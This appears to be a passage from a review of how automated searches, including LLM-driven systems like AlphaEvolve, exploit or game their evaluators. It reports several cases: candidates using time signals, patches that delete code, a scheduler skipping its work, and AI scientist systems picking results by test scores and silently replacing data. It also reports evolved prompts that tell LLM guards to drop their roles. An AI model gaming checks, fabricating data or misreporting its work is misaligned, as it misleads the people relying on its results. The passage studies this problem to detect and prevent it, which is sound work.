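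Candidates can also forget an ability that no current test requires. In one game from *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (de Jong and Pollack, 2003), candidates and tests are both lists of numbers. A candidate passes a test if it has at least as large a number in the position where the test's number is largest. If the first number is the largest in every current test, changing a candidate from (6, 7) to (7, 4) can raise its score but not lower it, even though its second number falls.

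One defence against cycling and forgetting is to keep old opponents. Rosin's "hall of fame", which Cartlidge describes, stores the best individual from every generation and uses a sample of them in later evaluations. However, as the store grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of it, so the search becomes more like one with a fixed evaluator and can get stuck on imperfect designs again.

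Finally, the two populations can settle into a state where both score well without improving. Cartlidge describes two populations of chess players that take turns to play white. If every player deliberately loses when playing black, everyone wins half their games, however badly they play. Cartlidge knew of no technique designed to prevent this. The remedy for lost signal can encourage a milder version of the same problem. In the numbers game, setting $\lambda$ too low tended to keep the two populations closely matched at a level below the best possible.

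Candidates can win half their comparisons while both populations improve, get worse or cycle, so the scores may not show which is happening. According to Cartlidge, Hillis tracked progress by testing the best network of each generation on every possible input. Few problems allow exhaustive testing, but a fixed benchmark can also track progress as long as it separates good candidates from bad ones. The human grades in the Red Queen Gödel Machine have a similar purpose. Another method is to play the current best candidate against the best opponents from all earlier generations. Steady progress and cycling produce different patterns of wins, though Cartlidge found that these patterns can be ambiguous.

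### Counting each test as a separate objective

Some of these failures arise because the search adds up test results. The only candidate that passes a rare test can have a low total, and if the search discards it, that ability is lost. Pareto co-evolution instead compares candidates test by test. It may discard a candidate only when another dominates it, meaning that the other does at least as well on every test and better on at least one.

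De Jong and Pollack give an example with three candidates and three tests, A to C. To see which tests are useful, add test D, which everyone passes, and test E, which nobody passes:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D | Test E | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 |
| Candidate 2 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| Candidate 3 | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | 3 |
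| Distinctions | 3 over 1, 3 over 2 | 1 over 2, 3 over 2 | 2 over 1, 2 over 3 | none | none | |

Candidates 1 and 2 pass the same number of tests. But candidate 3 passes every test that candidate 1 passes, and also test A, so it dominates candidate 1. No candidate dominates candidate 2, because only it passes test C. The search would therefore keep candidates 2 and 3.

The bottom row shows the distinctions that each test draws, which are the pairs of candidates in which one does better than the other. De Jong and Pollack score tests by these distinctions instead of by how many candidates fail. Every candidate fails test E, so it would earn the highest possible score under a rule like Hillis's but earns nothing here. Hillis had no such tests, because every list can be sorted. Without test B, candidate 2 would appear to dominate candidate 1, even though candidate 1 can do something that candidate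 2 cannot. B therefore matters, although it looks less useful than A because candidate 3 passes both.

A set of tests is complete for a group of candidates if it draws every distinction between them that any possible test could draw. One test for each ordered pair of candidates is enough, so a complete set for $n$ candidates never needs more than $n(n-1)$ tests, even if the number of possible tests is infinite. If new candidates are added, the set may need new tests to remain complete.

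De Jong and Pollack prove that comparing candidates on a complete set gives the same result as comparing them on the underlying objectives, the qualities that really matter. They call this ideal evaluation. Let $a_i$ be the value of candidate $a$ on underlying objective $i$, and $G(a, e)$ its result on test $e$. The proof assumes that for any two candidates $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{some } i \text{ has } a_i > b_i \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \text{some test } e \text{ has } G(a,e) > G(b,e).$$

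Every real advantage shows up on some possible test, and no test shows an advantage that isn't real. If $a$ does at least as well as $b$ on every test in a complete set, then $b$ has no advantage over $a$ on any objective, because some possible test would show such an advantage, and so would a test in the set.

DELPHI is an algorithm based on this result. It replaces an old candidate only with a new one that dominates it, and replaces a test only with an offspring that draws all the same distinctions and at least one more. It was tested on number games. In an easy game with two numbers, every method made some progress and DELPHI made the most. The hardest game had five numbers, and 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another, usually by more. In that game, only methods with the strict rule for replacing tests kept improving all five numbers, while the others improved some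 at the expense of the rest. These results are averages over 100 runs, but the games are artificial problems designed to satisfy the theorem's assumption.

The assumption is much harder to meet when the tests may be wrong. If every possible test checks only whether a list is in order, no set of them can separate a correct sort from a program that returns an empty list. A test with the wrong expected answer could fail a correct program and pass a faulty one. The algorithm might then keep that test because it distinguishes between the programs in a new way.

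A test of whether a program keeps equal items in their original order also distinguishes between candidates. If the algorithm keeps this test, it treats stable sorting as an objective, even if no one has decided whether stability is required. When the remaining candidates have different strengths, as candidates 2 and 3 do, someone still has to choose between them. Cartlidge adds that the group of undominated candidates can become very large and take a lot of computing to find.

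### Turning failed checks into tests

A computer can also derive new tests from a formal specification, without evolving them. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced counterexample-guided synthesis in 2006, as a way to complete partly written programs. It works as follows:

1. A synthesiser finds a program that passes all the tests collected so far.
2. A checker looks for an input on which that program violates the specification.
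3. If the checker finds one, that input becomes a new test and the process returns to step 1.
4. If the checker proves that there is no such input, the process ends with a correct program.

Suppose the specification requires the output to be a sorted list with the same items as the input, and the only test so far is the list 1, 2. A program that returns its input unchanged passes. The checker finds that this program fails on 2, 1, which becomes the second test. The next program swaps the first two items if they are in the wrong order, and the checker finds that it fails on 3, 2, 1. Each new test rules out the program that led to it, and usually many others with the same fault. A few tests can therefore guide the search even though there are infinitely many possible inputs.

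The result is only as good as the checker. The checker must cover every input, because finding no failure in a sample proves nothing about the inputs outside it. The method finds useful tests quickly, but someone must already have written a complete specification, because the checker cannot detect violations of a requirement that is missing from it.

Andrea Arcuri and Xin Yao also relied on a specification in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification* (2007). They evolved programs together with unit tests, which check a program's behaviour on particular inputs. Programs scored higher the more tests they passed, and tests scored higher the more programs failed them. Arcuri and Yao report success on seven problems.

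The specification determined whether an output was right, so evolution only had to find the test inputs. This approach doesn't need a checker that can prove a program correct, so a program can pass all the evolved tests and still be wrong. Without a specification, a test writer must also supply the expected outputs, and language models trained to write unit tests can get these wrong.

### Searching without a target score

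A different response to a bad score is to stop using one. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made this proposal in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots in a maze. If the score is closeness to the exit, the search favours robots that enter a dead end near the exit over robots on the longer path that leads there. Novelty search instead rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. Its score is the average distance from its final position $b(x)$ to the $k$ nearest final positions of other robots, past or present:

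$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}\big(b(x), b(x_i)\big).$$

In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in 3 of 40.

This formula still contains a standard, because someone had to choose the robot's final position as $b(x)$. In a closed maze, a search that keeps reaching new positions will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could find endless new positions outside, and novelty search rarely succeeded. The choice of $b(x)$ would be less obvious for sorting programs. If it describes the code, renaming a variable produces something new, but if it describes the outputs, a fast program and a slow one are the same. Choosing $b(x)$ means deciding which differences matter, and that question may still be unsettled.

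In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), Jonathan Brant and Stanley dropped the novelty score as well, and evolved mazes together with the robots that navigate them. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The search did not rank the robots or mazes that met this criterion. The criterion excludes impossible mazes, which are one way to lose the signal, but it admits very easy mazes as readily as interesting ones. In 2020, Brant and Stanley limited how many robots could qualify by solving the same maze, which favoured robots that solved less crowded mazes.

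The criterion sets the minimum a candidate must do, but doesn't determine which of the many qualifying results are worth having. On Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures, visitors made that choice themselves. In an automatic search, people can make the choice at the end, but by then the criterion has determined what they can choose from.

### AC/DC

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to language models. Its system, AC/DC, evolves a population of models together with the tasks that test them. It starts from at least three models, each a differently trained version of the same base model, and makes new ones by merging the weights of two parents and adding noise. A larger language model writes the tasks, each with a question, an answer and a scoring program.

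The system records which tasks each model solves. It keeps the model with the highest overall score and favours others that solve tasks which better-scoring models fail. Models and tasks must also meet minimal criteria. A judge removes models that produce gibberish, and if no model can solve a task, the system replaces it with the task it came from. Every five generations, the task writer makes some tasks harder, some easier and some different, depending on how many models solved them. Another judge rejects new tasks that are too similar to old ones.

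After 50 generations, Dai and colleagues selected groups of three or eight models and tested them on eight standard benchmarks, which the search had not used. They measured coverage, the percentage of questions that at least one model in the group answered correctly. They also tried methods for picking a single answer from the group. The table gives the average difference for groups of eight, in percentage points, across four model families:

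| Eight AC/DC models compared with | Coverage | Single chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| a general model of the same size, asked eight times | +2.04 | +1.05 |
| a much larger model from the same family, asked once | +10.19 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, asked once | +2.99 | −7.17 |

The 10-point gain over larger models is mostly due to having eight attempts instead of one. An ordinary small model asked eight times already beats the larger model by about 8 points. The remaining 2 points are an average of results ranging from a gain of 7.04 for the DeepSeek family to a loss of 1.04 for Qwen2.

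A more direct test of changing the evaluator is to compare evolving the models on a fixed set of generated tasks with evolving the tasks as well. With eight models, evolving both improved the results by 3.62 points. The minimal criterion for models, a gibberish filter, mattered about as much as the selection for novelty. With groups of three, removing the filter lowered the results by 2.46 points, and removing the novelty selection lowered them by 2.39.

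AC/DC has no target score for the benchmarks, but it relies on other standards. The model that writes the tasks and their answers never changes, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the search can explore. People wrote the first tasks, and the judges' prompts determine what counts as gibberish and what counts as new. AC/DC removes tasks that no model solves, which discards broken tasks but also those that are merely too hard for the current models. This filter would still keep a task with a wrong answer if one model made the same mistake. Such errors seem to be rare, since three expert reviewers rated 97.8% of a sample of 47 tasks as correct. They rated only 37.8% as creative, though that was well above the 6.1% for tasks from standard benchmarks.

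During the search, AC/DC limited answers to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and this technical setting became a standard that favoured models with short answers. That preference happened to suit the benchmark, which had its own limit of 1,024 tokens. On one physics question that Dai and colleagues examine, most of the comparison models exceeded the benchmark's limit, while an AC/DC model answered within it.

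## Case reports from researchers who rewrote the score between runs

Most of the methods above change the tests but keep the rule for a correct answer fixed. Researchers who use AlphaEvolve and similar systems often rewrite the rule as well, by hand, after looking at the last run's output. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi describes this in detail in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*. The project took about eleven AlphaEvolve runs, each lasting three hours to two days, and Bérczi kept revising the evaluator between them.

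### The problem of ranking singularities

A curve or surface defined by polynomial equations can have singular points, where it crosses itself or comes to a sharp point. The curve $y^2 = x^3 + x^2$, for example, crosses itself at the origin. Substituting $y = xt$ turns the equation into

$$x^2(t^2 - x - 1) = 0.$$

Dividing out the factor $x^2$ leaves $t^2 = x + 1$, a smooth parabola. The new variable $t$ is the slope $y/x$. The two branches passed through the origin with slopes 1 and −1, so they now pass through two different points. Mathematicians call this operation a blow-up. Harder singularities need many blow-ups, and showing that the process ends requires a proof.

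Modern proofs use a ranking function, which gives each singularity a value that falls with every blow-up. The values come from a set in which nothing can fall forever, such as lists of whole numbers compared in dictionary order. This works for equations over the real or complex numbers, but breaks down in characteristic $p$, a kind of arithmetic in which adding $p$ copies of 1 gives 0. There, the usual rankings can stay level or rise. In an example Bérczi works through, the main quantity stays at 2 while the secondary one rises from 2 to 3. The general problem was still open in dimension four and above when Bérczi wrote.

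Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process. It stores only the exponents in an equation and chooses each blow-up by a fixed rule. It also keeps a "boundary" record of how much earlier blow-ups have contributed to each variable. A candidate is a short program that turns 26 measurements of the current state into a list of numbers called the rank. The evaluator simulates up to 30 blow-ups on each test equation and counts how often the rank breaks the rules.

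### Bérczi's revisions

| Problem | Revision | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The search rejected any candidate whose rank ever stopped falling | Require an improvement within every five steps | change of goal |
| Candidates exploited signals that track time | Restrict the inputs and check for hidden memory | omission |
| One measurement examined the wrong terms of the equation | Correct the measurement | implementation error |
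| Ranks were real numbers, which can fall forever | Convert them to whole numbers | omission |
| A winning function failed on a new equation | Extend the test set from 71 to 100 equations | omission |

The earliest evaluator required the rank to fall at every step. The replacement looks at the best rank so far. If $R_k$ is the rank after $k$ steps and $B_k$ is the lowest of $R_0, \dots, R_k$, the new rule is

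$$B_{k+m} < B_k, \quad \text{with } m = 5.$$

The ranks 9, 9, 10, 7, 8, 6 break the old rule three times but satisfy the new one, because the best value falls from 9 to 7 and then to 6.

The old evaluator correctly measured strict descent, which was what Bérczi had wanted. Bérczi changed the goal after the early runs showed that strict descent was too demanding. The new goal would still be enough to prove that the process ends, since a value that cannot fall forever cannot keep improving every five steps. But the same argument works for every 50 steps, so Bérczi had to choose the length of the delay, and did so with what the paper calls a pragmatic balance. The original score would have rejected the three best functions in the paper, because all of them have some steps at which the rank rises.

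Bérczi also narrowed the goal. The first test set mixed four characteristics and several dimensions, and after a long run the best candidate solved only 14 cases, with 1,668 violations. Later runs covered only equations in dimension 4 and characteristic 3 that start with $z^3$.

The time signals are a clear case of gaming. In the first few runs, candidates had access to quantities such as the number of blow-ups so far. A rank that counts down as this number goes up will always fall, whatever happens to the singularity. Bérczi restricted each candidate to a fixed list of measurements and had the evaluator run it twice on the same list to check that the answers matched. The repeat run detects randomness and stored memory, but not a measurement that itself tracks time.

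AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations on the first 71 test equations of the narrower kind after 26 hours. The function's ranks were real numbers, which can keep decreasing forever (1, ½, ¼ and so on), so even a perfect score would not have pointed to a proof. Bérczi therefore had the next run also evolve a conversion to whole numbers, and that run reached zero violations too.

GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, then found an equation outside the test set on which the whole-number function failed:

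$$z^3 + x^{12} + y^6 + w^9y^4 + x^9y^8w^{10}.$$

After a few steps the second number in the rank reached 915, then increased. Ranks are ordered like words in a dictionary, so improvements in the third and fourth numbers could not make up for the increase. Bérczi added this equation and 28 others. This resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, except that no checker could rule out remaining failures.

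The scoring formula changed at the same time, to

$$2N_{\text{solved}} - \sum_i \tanh\left(\frac{v_i}{10}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the number of violations on equation $i$. Under a simple total, cutting one equation's violations from 25 to 15 is worth as much as clearing ten equations that have one violation each. Under the new formula the first change gains about 0.08 and the second about 21. The search therefore concentrates on solving more equations instead of making hopeless cases slightly less bad.

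About four hours later, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations on any of the 100 equations. Bérczi had changed the tests and the formula together and had started the search from the previous winner, so it is unclear which change mattered. All 100 equations were also part of the search, so no held-out test supports the conjecture that the function works more widely.

### A step counter in the final score

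The perfect scores may depend partly on another time signal. One of the 26 measurements is the boundary total, which adds up the contributions of earlier blow-ups. Under the simulator's published rules, applied by hand to the test equation $z^3 + x^6 + y^6 + w^6$, each of the first six blow-ups lowers one exponent by 3, after which only $z^3$ is left. The rules never remove this term. Later blow-ups don't change the equation, but from the eighth onwards each one adds 3 to the boundary total.

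The boundary total is then the only measurement that changes. The evaluator still requires an improvement every five steps until step 30, so a candidate can pass only if its rank falls as the total grows. All three winning functions contain a term that lowers the rank in this way.

Bérczi includes boundary data because, in real resolution algorithms, the record of earlier blow-ups is a legitimate part of the current state, and rankings are allowed to depend on it. But in this example the rank keeps falling while the equation stays the same. Without the 30-step limit, the simulation would never end, and no whole-number rank could fall forever. The code may differ from the published description. If it does not, the evaluator has an implementation error, because it still requires progress when no more is possible. Running the winning functions for several thousand steps would be a simple way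 to check.

### Loopholes in 67 AlphaEvolve problems

Georgiev and colleagues give less detail about each of their 67 problems, but they encountered a wider variety of loopholes, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". One source of these loopholes was checking a condition only at selected points.

Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ passes because it equals 1 at every multiple of 0.1, but it equals −1 halfway between them. Halving the spacing catches this function but misses $\cos(40\pi x)$. A reliable check needs a limit on how fast the function can change. If its slope is never steeper than $L$ and the points are $h$ apart, the function can fall at most $Lh/2$ below its lowest checked value. For $\cos(20\pi x)$ that is about 3.1, so a lowest checked value of 1 is too small to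 guarantee that the function stays positive.

In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. The search always found a highly irregular function whose integrals the evaluator misestimated, which produced an impossibly high score. They say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which restricts the candidates without changing the score. On another problem, they used two evaluators, a fast one with ordinary rounding errors and a slower one with exact fractions.

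Their problem on triangles in graphs shows an exploit and its repair in full. The edge density of a large graph is the share of pairs of vertices that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples that are all joined to each other. The goal is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each plotted as a point on a chart of the two densities. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better scores for smaller areas under the lines.

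The area soon fell below the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid answer. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line can pass beneath it. For example, there are graphs with edge density 1/2 and no triangles, and graphs with edge density 2/3 and triangle density 2/9. At an edge density of 7/12, midway between them, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the lowest possible value is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

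This was an implementation error, because the researchers had meant to measure an area that valid graphs could justify. In the repaired score, each point has a horizontal line to its left and a line of slope 3 to its right, and known inequalities guarantee that the true curve never rises above either line. At 7/12, the same two graphs now give 0.222, a poor but valid upper bound that the search can improve only by finding better graphs. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

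The researchers noticed the error because they already knew the answer. On an open problem, an unexpected result is harder to interpret. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which constants made an inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve to rule out all the others, but it could not rule out some of them. This time the evaluator was right, and the researchers had overlooked a consequence of requiring the polynomial's roots to sum to zero. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities.

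### Language models inside the evaluator

Two of the experiments by Georgiev and colleagues used evaluators that called cheap language models. In the first, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden function by questioning a model that knew it. The model had instructions never to reveal the function, but it began its replies to some questions by stating it. The best programs quickly provoked such replies. The researchers then closed the loophole by counting every reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". The model still often gave wrong answers, so the score remained noisy.

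The second experiment was a logic puzzle about three guards, some of whom lie, and a prize of up to $110. AlphaEvolve quickly found a strategy that wins the full amount every time if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83 because it asked the guards how they would answer another question, and the cheap models playing them often got this wrong. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then moved on to instructions telling the guards to drop their roles and tell the truth, and the last of these earned the full $110.

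An implementation error in the evaluator scored a correct solution $27 below its real value, and any candidate that could manipulate the guards would gain that $27. An unreliable evaluator can therefore do more damage than adding noise to the ranking, because it also rewards candidates that exploit the evaluator.

### Guiding the search with scores and advice

Continuous scores can guide a search well, but they also reward near misses. Georgiev and colleagues dealt with this in a problem about how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. For each pair of spheres whose centres were a distance $d < 2$ apart, the evaluator added a penalty of $2 - d$, so the search could reduce the overlaps gradually. The researchers accepted an arrangement only when the total penalty was below about $10^{-20}$, small enough for a mathematical argument to turn the arrangement into an exact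 solution. This method raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The soft penalties in Google Cloud's guide need a similarly strict final check, or a near miss can pass as a solution.

Changing the prompt can also improve results, with no change to the score. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small sets of points with a certain property in a grid of $q^2$ points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. When they repeated the experiment and told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, it found sets that did. When $q$ is about 10,000, $q^{3/2}$ is roughly ten times $q \log q$. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, but they give no figures.

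Case reports are hard to interpret because someone who has just studied a failed run knows more about the problem and is likely to write a better prompt as well as a better evaluator. If both change before the next run, readers may credit the new evaluator with an improvement that came from the prompt.

### A judge for mathematical value

The scores so far measure quantities that a computer can calculate. Mathematicians also want results that explain something, and Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used a judge to assess this in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to look for bijections, which pair every member of one set with exactly one member of another. The bijections involved Dyck paths, which are staircase paths that never cross below a diagonal.

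Part of the score came from running each program on every path of a small size. This part averaged the share of the target set that the program reached, the share of its outputs that were distinct, and the share that were valid. The judge supplied the rest of the score after looking for cheating and checking that the code matched its description, and it gave higher marks to simple programs that revealed a structural link between the two sets.

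OpenEvolve found one known bijection after 60 rounds, but it failed to find a second known one and did not solve the third problem, which is open. The calculated scores gave it little guidance. The 73 programs in the successful run contained 26 different mappings, but these produced only 10 different values for the share of the target set reached. A high score could also be misleading. On the second problem, the best program reached 13 of 14 target permutations (reorderings of a list), but these were exactly the ones that satisfied an additional restriction. The program may therefore have solved a related problem rather than come close to solving the intended one.

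Some programs listed both sets and paired the first item with the first, the second with the second, and so on, which gives a bijection but explains nothing. Brown and colleagues told the models not to do this and told the judge to give such programs zero. On the open problem, another program then got a nearly perfect score by searching through the paths until it found one with the required value. Both loopholes were omissions from the scoring rules, since any mathematician would reject these programs on sight. Each repair ruled out only one way to cheat.

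The judge was also inconsistent. When the same model scored the same program several times, its marks covered the entire possible range, which made it impossible to choose a good weight for them. If a cheating program gets 1.0 on the calculated part and an honest one gets 0.8, the judge's marks need a weight of more than 1/6 to put the honest program ahead, even when the judge correctly gives the cheating program 0 and the honest one 1. But at that weight, random variation in the judge's marks can move a program's total by 0.17. Reaching one more permutation out of 14 adds 0.07 to just one of the three calculated shares, so this variation could easily outweigh real progress.

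Brown and colleagues recommend using language models only to filter out cheating programs, and scoring the rest by other methods. This should help when the model is asked a specific question, such as whether a program lists both sets in full. The filter can still make mistakes, but a chance high score from the model no longer puts one honest program ahead of another.

In another task, they tried to find an interesting family of objects that a given formula counts. They could check the counts automatically, but they found it hard to define what makes such a family interesting, so they could not write a good prompt for the judge. Because that requirement was undecided, a filter would not have helped, and a more consistent judge would still have been applying somebody's guess.

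### Missing comparisons

These accounts show how loopholes arise and in what order people repair them, but none reports how many runs each loophole spoiled or compares two runs that differ only in the evaluator. The closest is the experiment with and without a hint, which changed the prompt rather than the score. One of Brown and colleagues' runs, with 200 rounds, cost about $10, so comparing ten runs with the old score to ten with the new one would have cost about $200.

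## Observed exploitation of gaps in the score

Audits can show how often searches exploit their evaluators, because auditors re-examine each of a known number of successful candidates. An early audit examined automated bug-repair tools, including GenProg, the tool that "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list.

### Bug repairs that passed their tests

GenProg edits a faulty program until it passes all the project's tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in programs such as PHP and Python, and the developers of two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, reported comparable success. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tests on the published patches, then checked whether those that passed were correct. They found no earlier systematic check of this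 kind.

| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a patch that really passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

More than half of GenProg's reported repairs were due to implementation errors in the evaluator. PHP's test script is itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP, so if a bad patch crashed the script, GenProg could record a pass. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that the image it produced was correct.

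Most of the patches that did pass exploited omissions in the tests. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting some code or ending a function early. In one case, a check against integer overflow was rejecting valid input. The patches removed the check and passed, because the tests included an input that it wrongly rejected but none that it should reject. This reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

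Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 defects and correctly repaired 3, at least as many as any of the other tools.

They also improved the evaluator by correcting the test scripts and adding tests that exposed the bad patches, then repeated the GenProg runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. One likely reason GenProg found no correct repairs is that its edits could produce few of them. Another is that most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a nearly correct repair scored the same as no repair.

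### Patches written by language models

Language models now write much better patches than these tools did, but some bad patches still pass the tests. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real problems in open-source projects, and a grader runs some of the project's tests on the result. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines passing patches from three systems. According to a summary in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), running all the available tests showed that 7.8% of these patches were wrong on average.

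The researchers also generated new tests and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' own patches on some inputs. A patch that differs is not necessarily wrong, because the bug description may allow more than one behaviour.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked people who maintain such projects to review AI-written patches. The Decoder reports that four experienced developers reviewed 296 patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, often because the patch did not fix the underlying problem. LeadDev puts the share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

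Some of these rejections reflect how strict the reviewers were. For comparison, METR mixed in human-written patches that were known to be good, and the reviewers approved only 68% of them. If the AI patches had been equally good, the reviewers would have rejected about 32% of them, but the actual rejection rate was roughly 18 to 35 percentage points higher. The grader seems to make the opposite error, rejecting a valid patch, less often. In a sample of 31 patches for 27 problems, METR found this error on only one problem.

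### A scheduler that skips its work

A database runs many transactions at once, and some have to wait because they need the same data. A scheduler chooses an order that shortens the total time, called the makespan. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, used this task to compare three search strategies, running each one 40 times for 200 steps. The evaluator gives a scheduler three sets of 100 transactions and computes

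$$\text{score} = \frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}.$$

Before scoring, the evaluator checks that the schedule is a reordering of the transactions it contains, but not that all 100 are there. The sorting evaluator that accepted an empty list had the same kind of omission.

| Strategy | Average score of one run | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
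| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program schedules one transaction from each set of 100 and skips the rest. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced programs that do this. At that rate, a study with one run would have a 5% chance of seeing the exploit, and a study with three runs about 15%. Oved and colleagues point out that papers in this field usually report one to three runs.

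The exploit may also have distorted the averages. If both of those runs scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, worse than the averages for the other two strategies. A comparison of search methods can therefore favour the one that exploits the evaluator most often. Oved and colleagues kept the faulty evaluator so their results would be comparable with earlier work, although checking the number of transactions would have closed the gap.

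### Searching for inputs that expose a winner

AIChilles is a tool that looks for such gaps automatically. It searches for valid inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written program it evolved from. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the tool to 30 top-scoring programs from searches that covered three search systems, two language models and five tasks.

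They found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 of these the evolved program was much slower than the original, in 11 it used much more memory, in 7 it crashed or gave an invalid result, and in 6 its solution was worse. One of the crashes was in a program that decides how many copies to make of each "expert", a component of some large language models. The original program assigns one copy at a time. The evolved version assigns up to 20 at a time from a list of the busiest experts, and crashes if there are only eight experts to list.

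The crash is clearly a fault. The slower programs are harder to classify, because a better schedule may be worth some extra computing time. AIChilles reports a weakness when the evolved program takes more than a chosen multiple of the original's time, so choosing the multiple means deciding how much extra time a better solution is worth.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses in programs produced by AdaEvolve, one of the search systems. They first added a warning to the prompt, but the resulting program for every task still had at least one weakness. They then changed the evaluator so that AIChilles spent 100 steps searching for inputs on which each new candidate did worse. If it found one, the candidate received a score of −100 and the model was shown that input.

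| Task (higher scores are better) | Human-written program | Evolved | Evolved with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on processors | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Scheduling transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Reordering table rows for a language model | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Copying experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |

The gain disappeared on one task and shrank on two, but grew on a fourth. On a fifth task, neither version beat the human-written program. Zhou and colleagues give one score per condition, so chance may explain some of the differences.

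A smaller gain does not prove that the original gain came from gaming. The penalty is strict, since a candidate that does better on nearly every input but worse on one gets the same −100 as a useless candidate. AIChilles found no remaining weaknesses in the final programs, but it had also selected them, so this was not a held-out test. AIChilles also relies on the existing quality score, so it would probably rate a scheduler that skips transactions above the original.

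### Choosing results by their test scores

Machine learning researchers normally choose a method by its results on training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. If a search uses the test data to choose between candidates, that data is no longer held out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this mistake in two "AI scientist" systems, which plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results.

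Luo and colleagues took five versions of a research project, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test results, and had each system's selection step choose one. They then reversed the test results, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, and repeated the selection. Each system made 200 choices in each condition.

| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
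|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Only the test results had changed, so they must have influenced the choices. The experiment does not measure how much this influence inflates results in ordinary use, where a version that does well on validation usually does well on the test too.

Luo and colleagues also gave the systems data with 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, which limited honest test accuracy to about 80% or 70%. Four of the 20 runs by The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97%. These scores were a sign that something was wrong, like the impossible areas in the mathematicians' triangle problem. The system had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up, and the finished papers did not always mention this.

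Such faults are hard to find in the finished paper. A language model checking for four kinds of fault was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, against 50% for guessing. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. A judge that reads only papers therefore has little chance of noticing these faults, and judges are also lenient towards AI-written papers.

### Three runs of automated alignment research

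In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three runs that show how agents respond to different kinds of score. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on the same task and knew how their work would be scored. They submitted hypotheses with results, saw the scores on a shared leaderboard, and could read each other's work. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The scores came from held-out data, but the agents could still optimise against them because they received a score for every submission.

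During each run, the team made copies of an agent's conversation and asked each copy what it was working on. A judge then compared the stated goal and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted. The agents could lie in these interviews, and the questions may have influenced the answers, but the interviews helped the team find parts of the logs to read.

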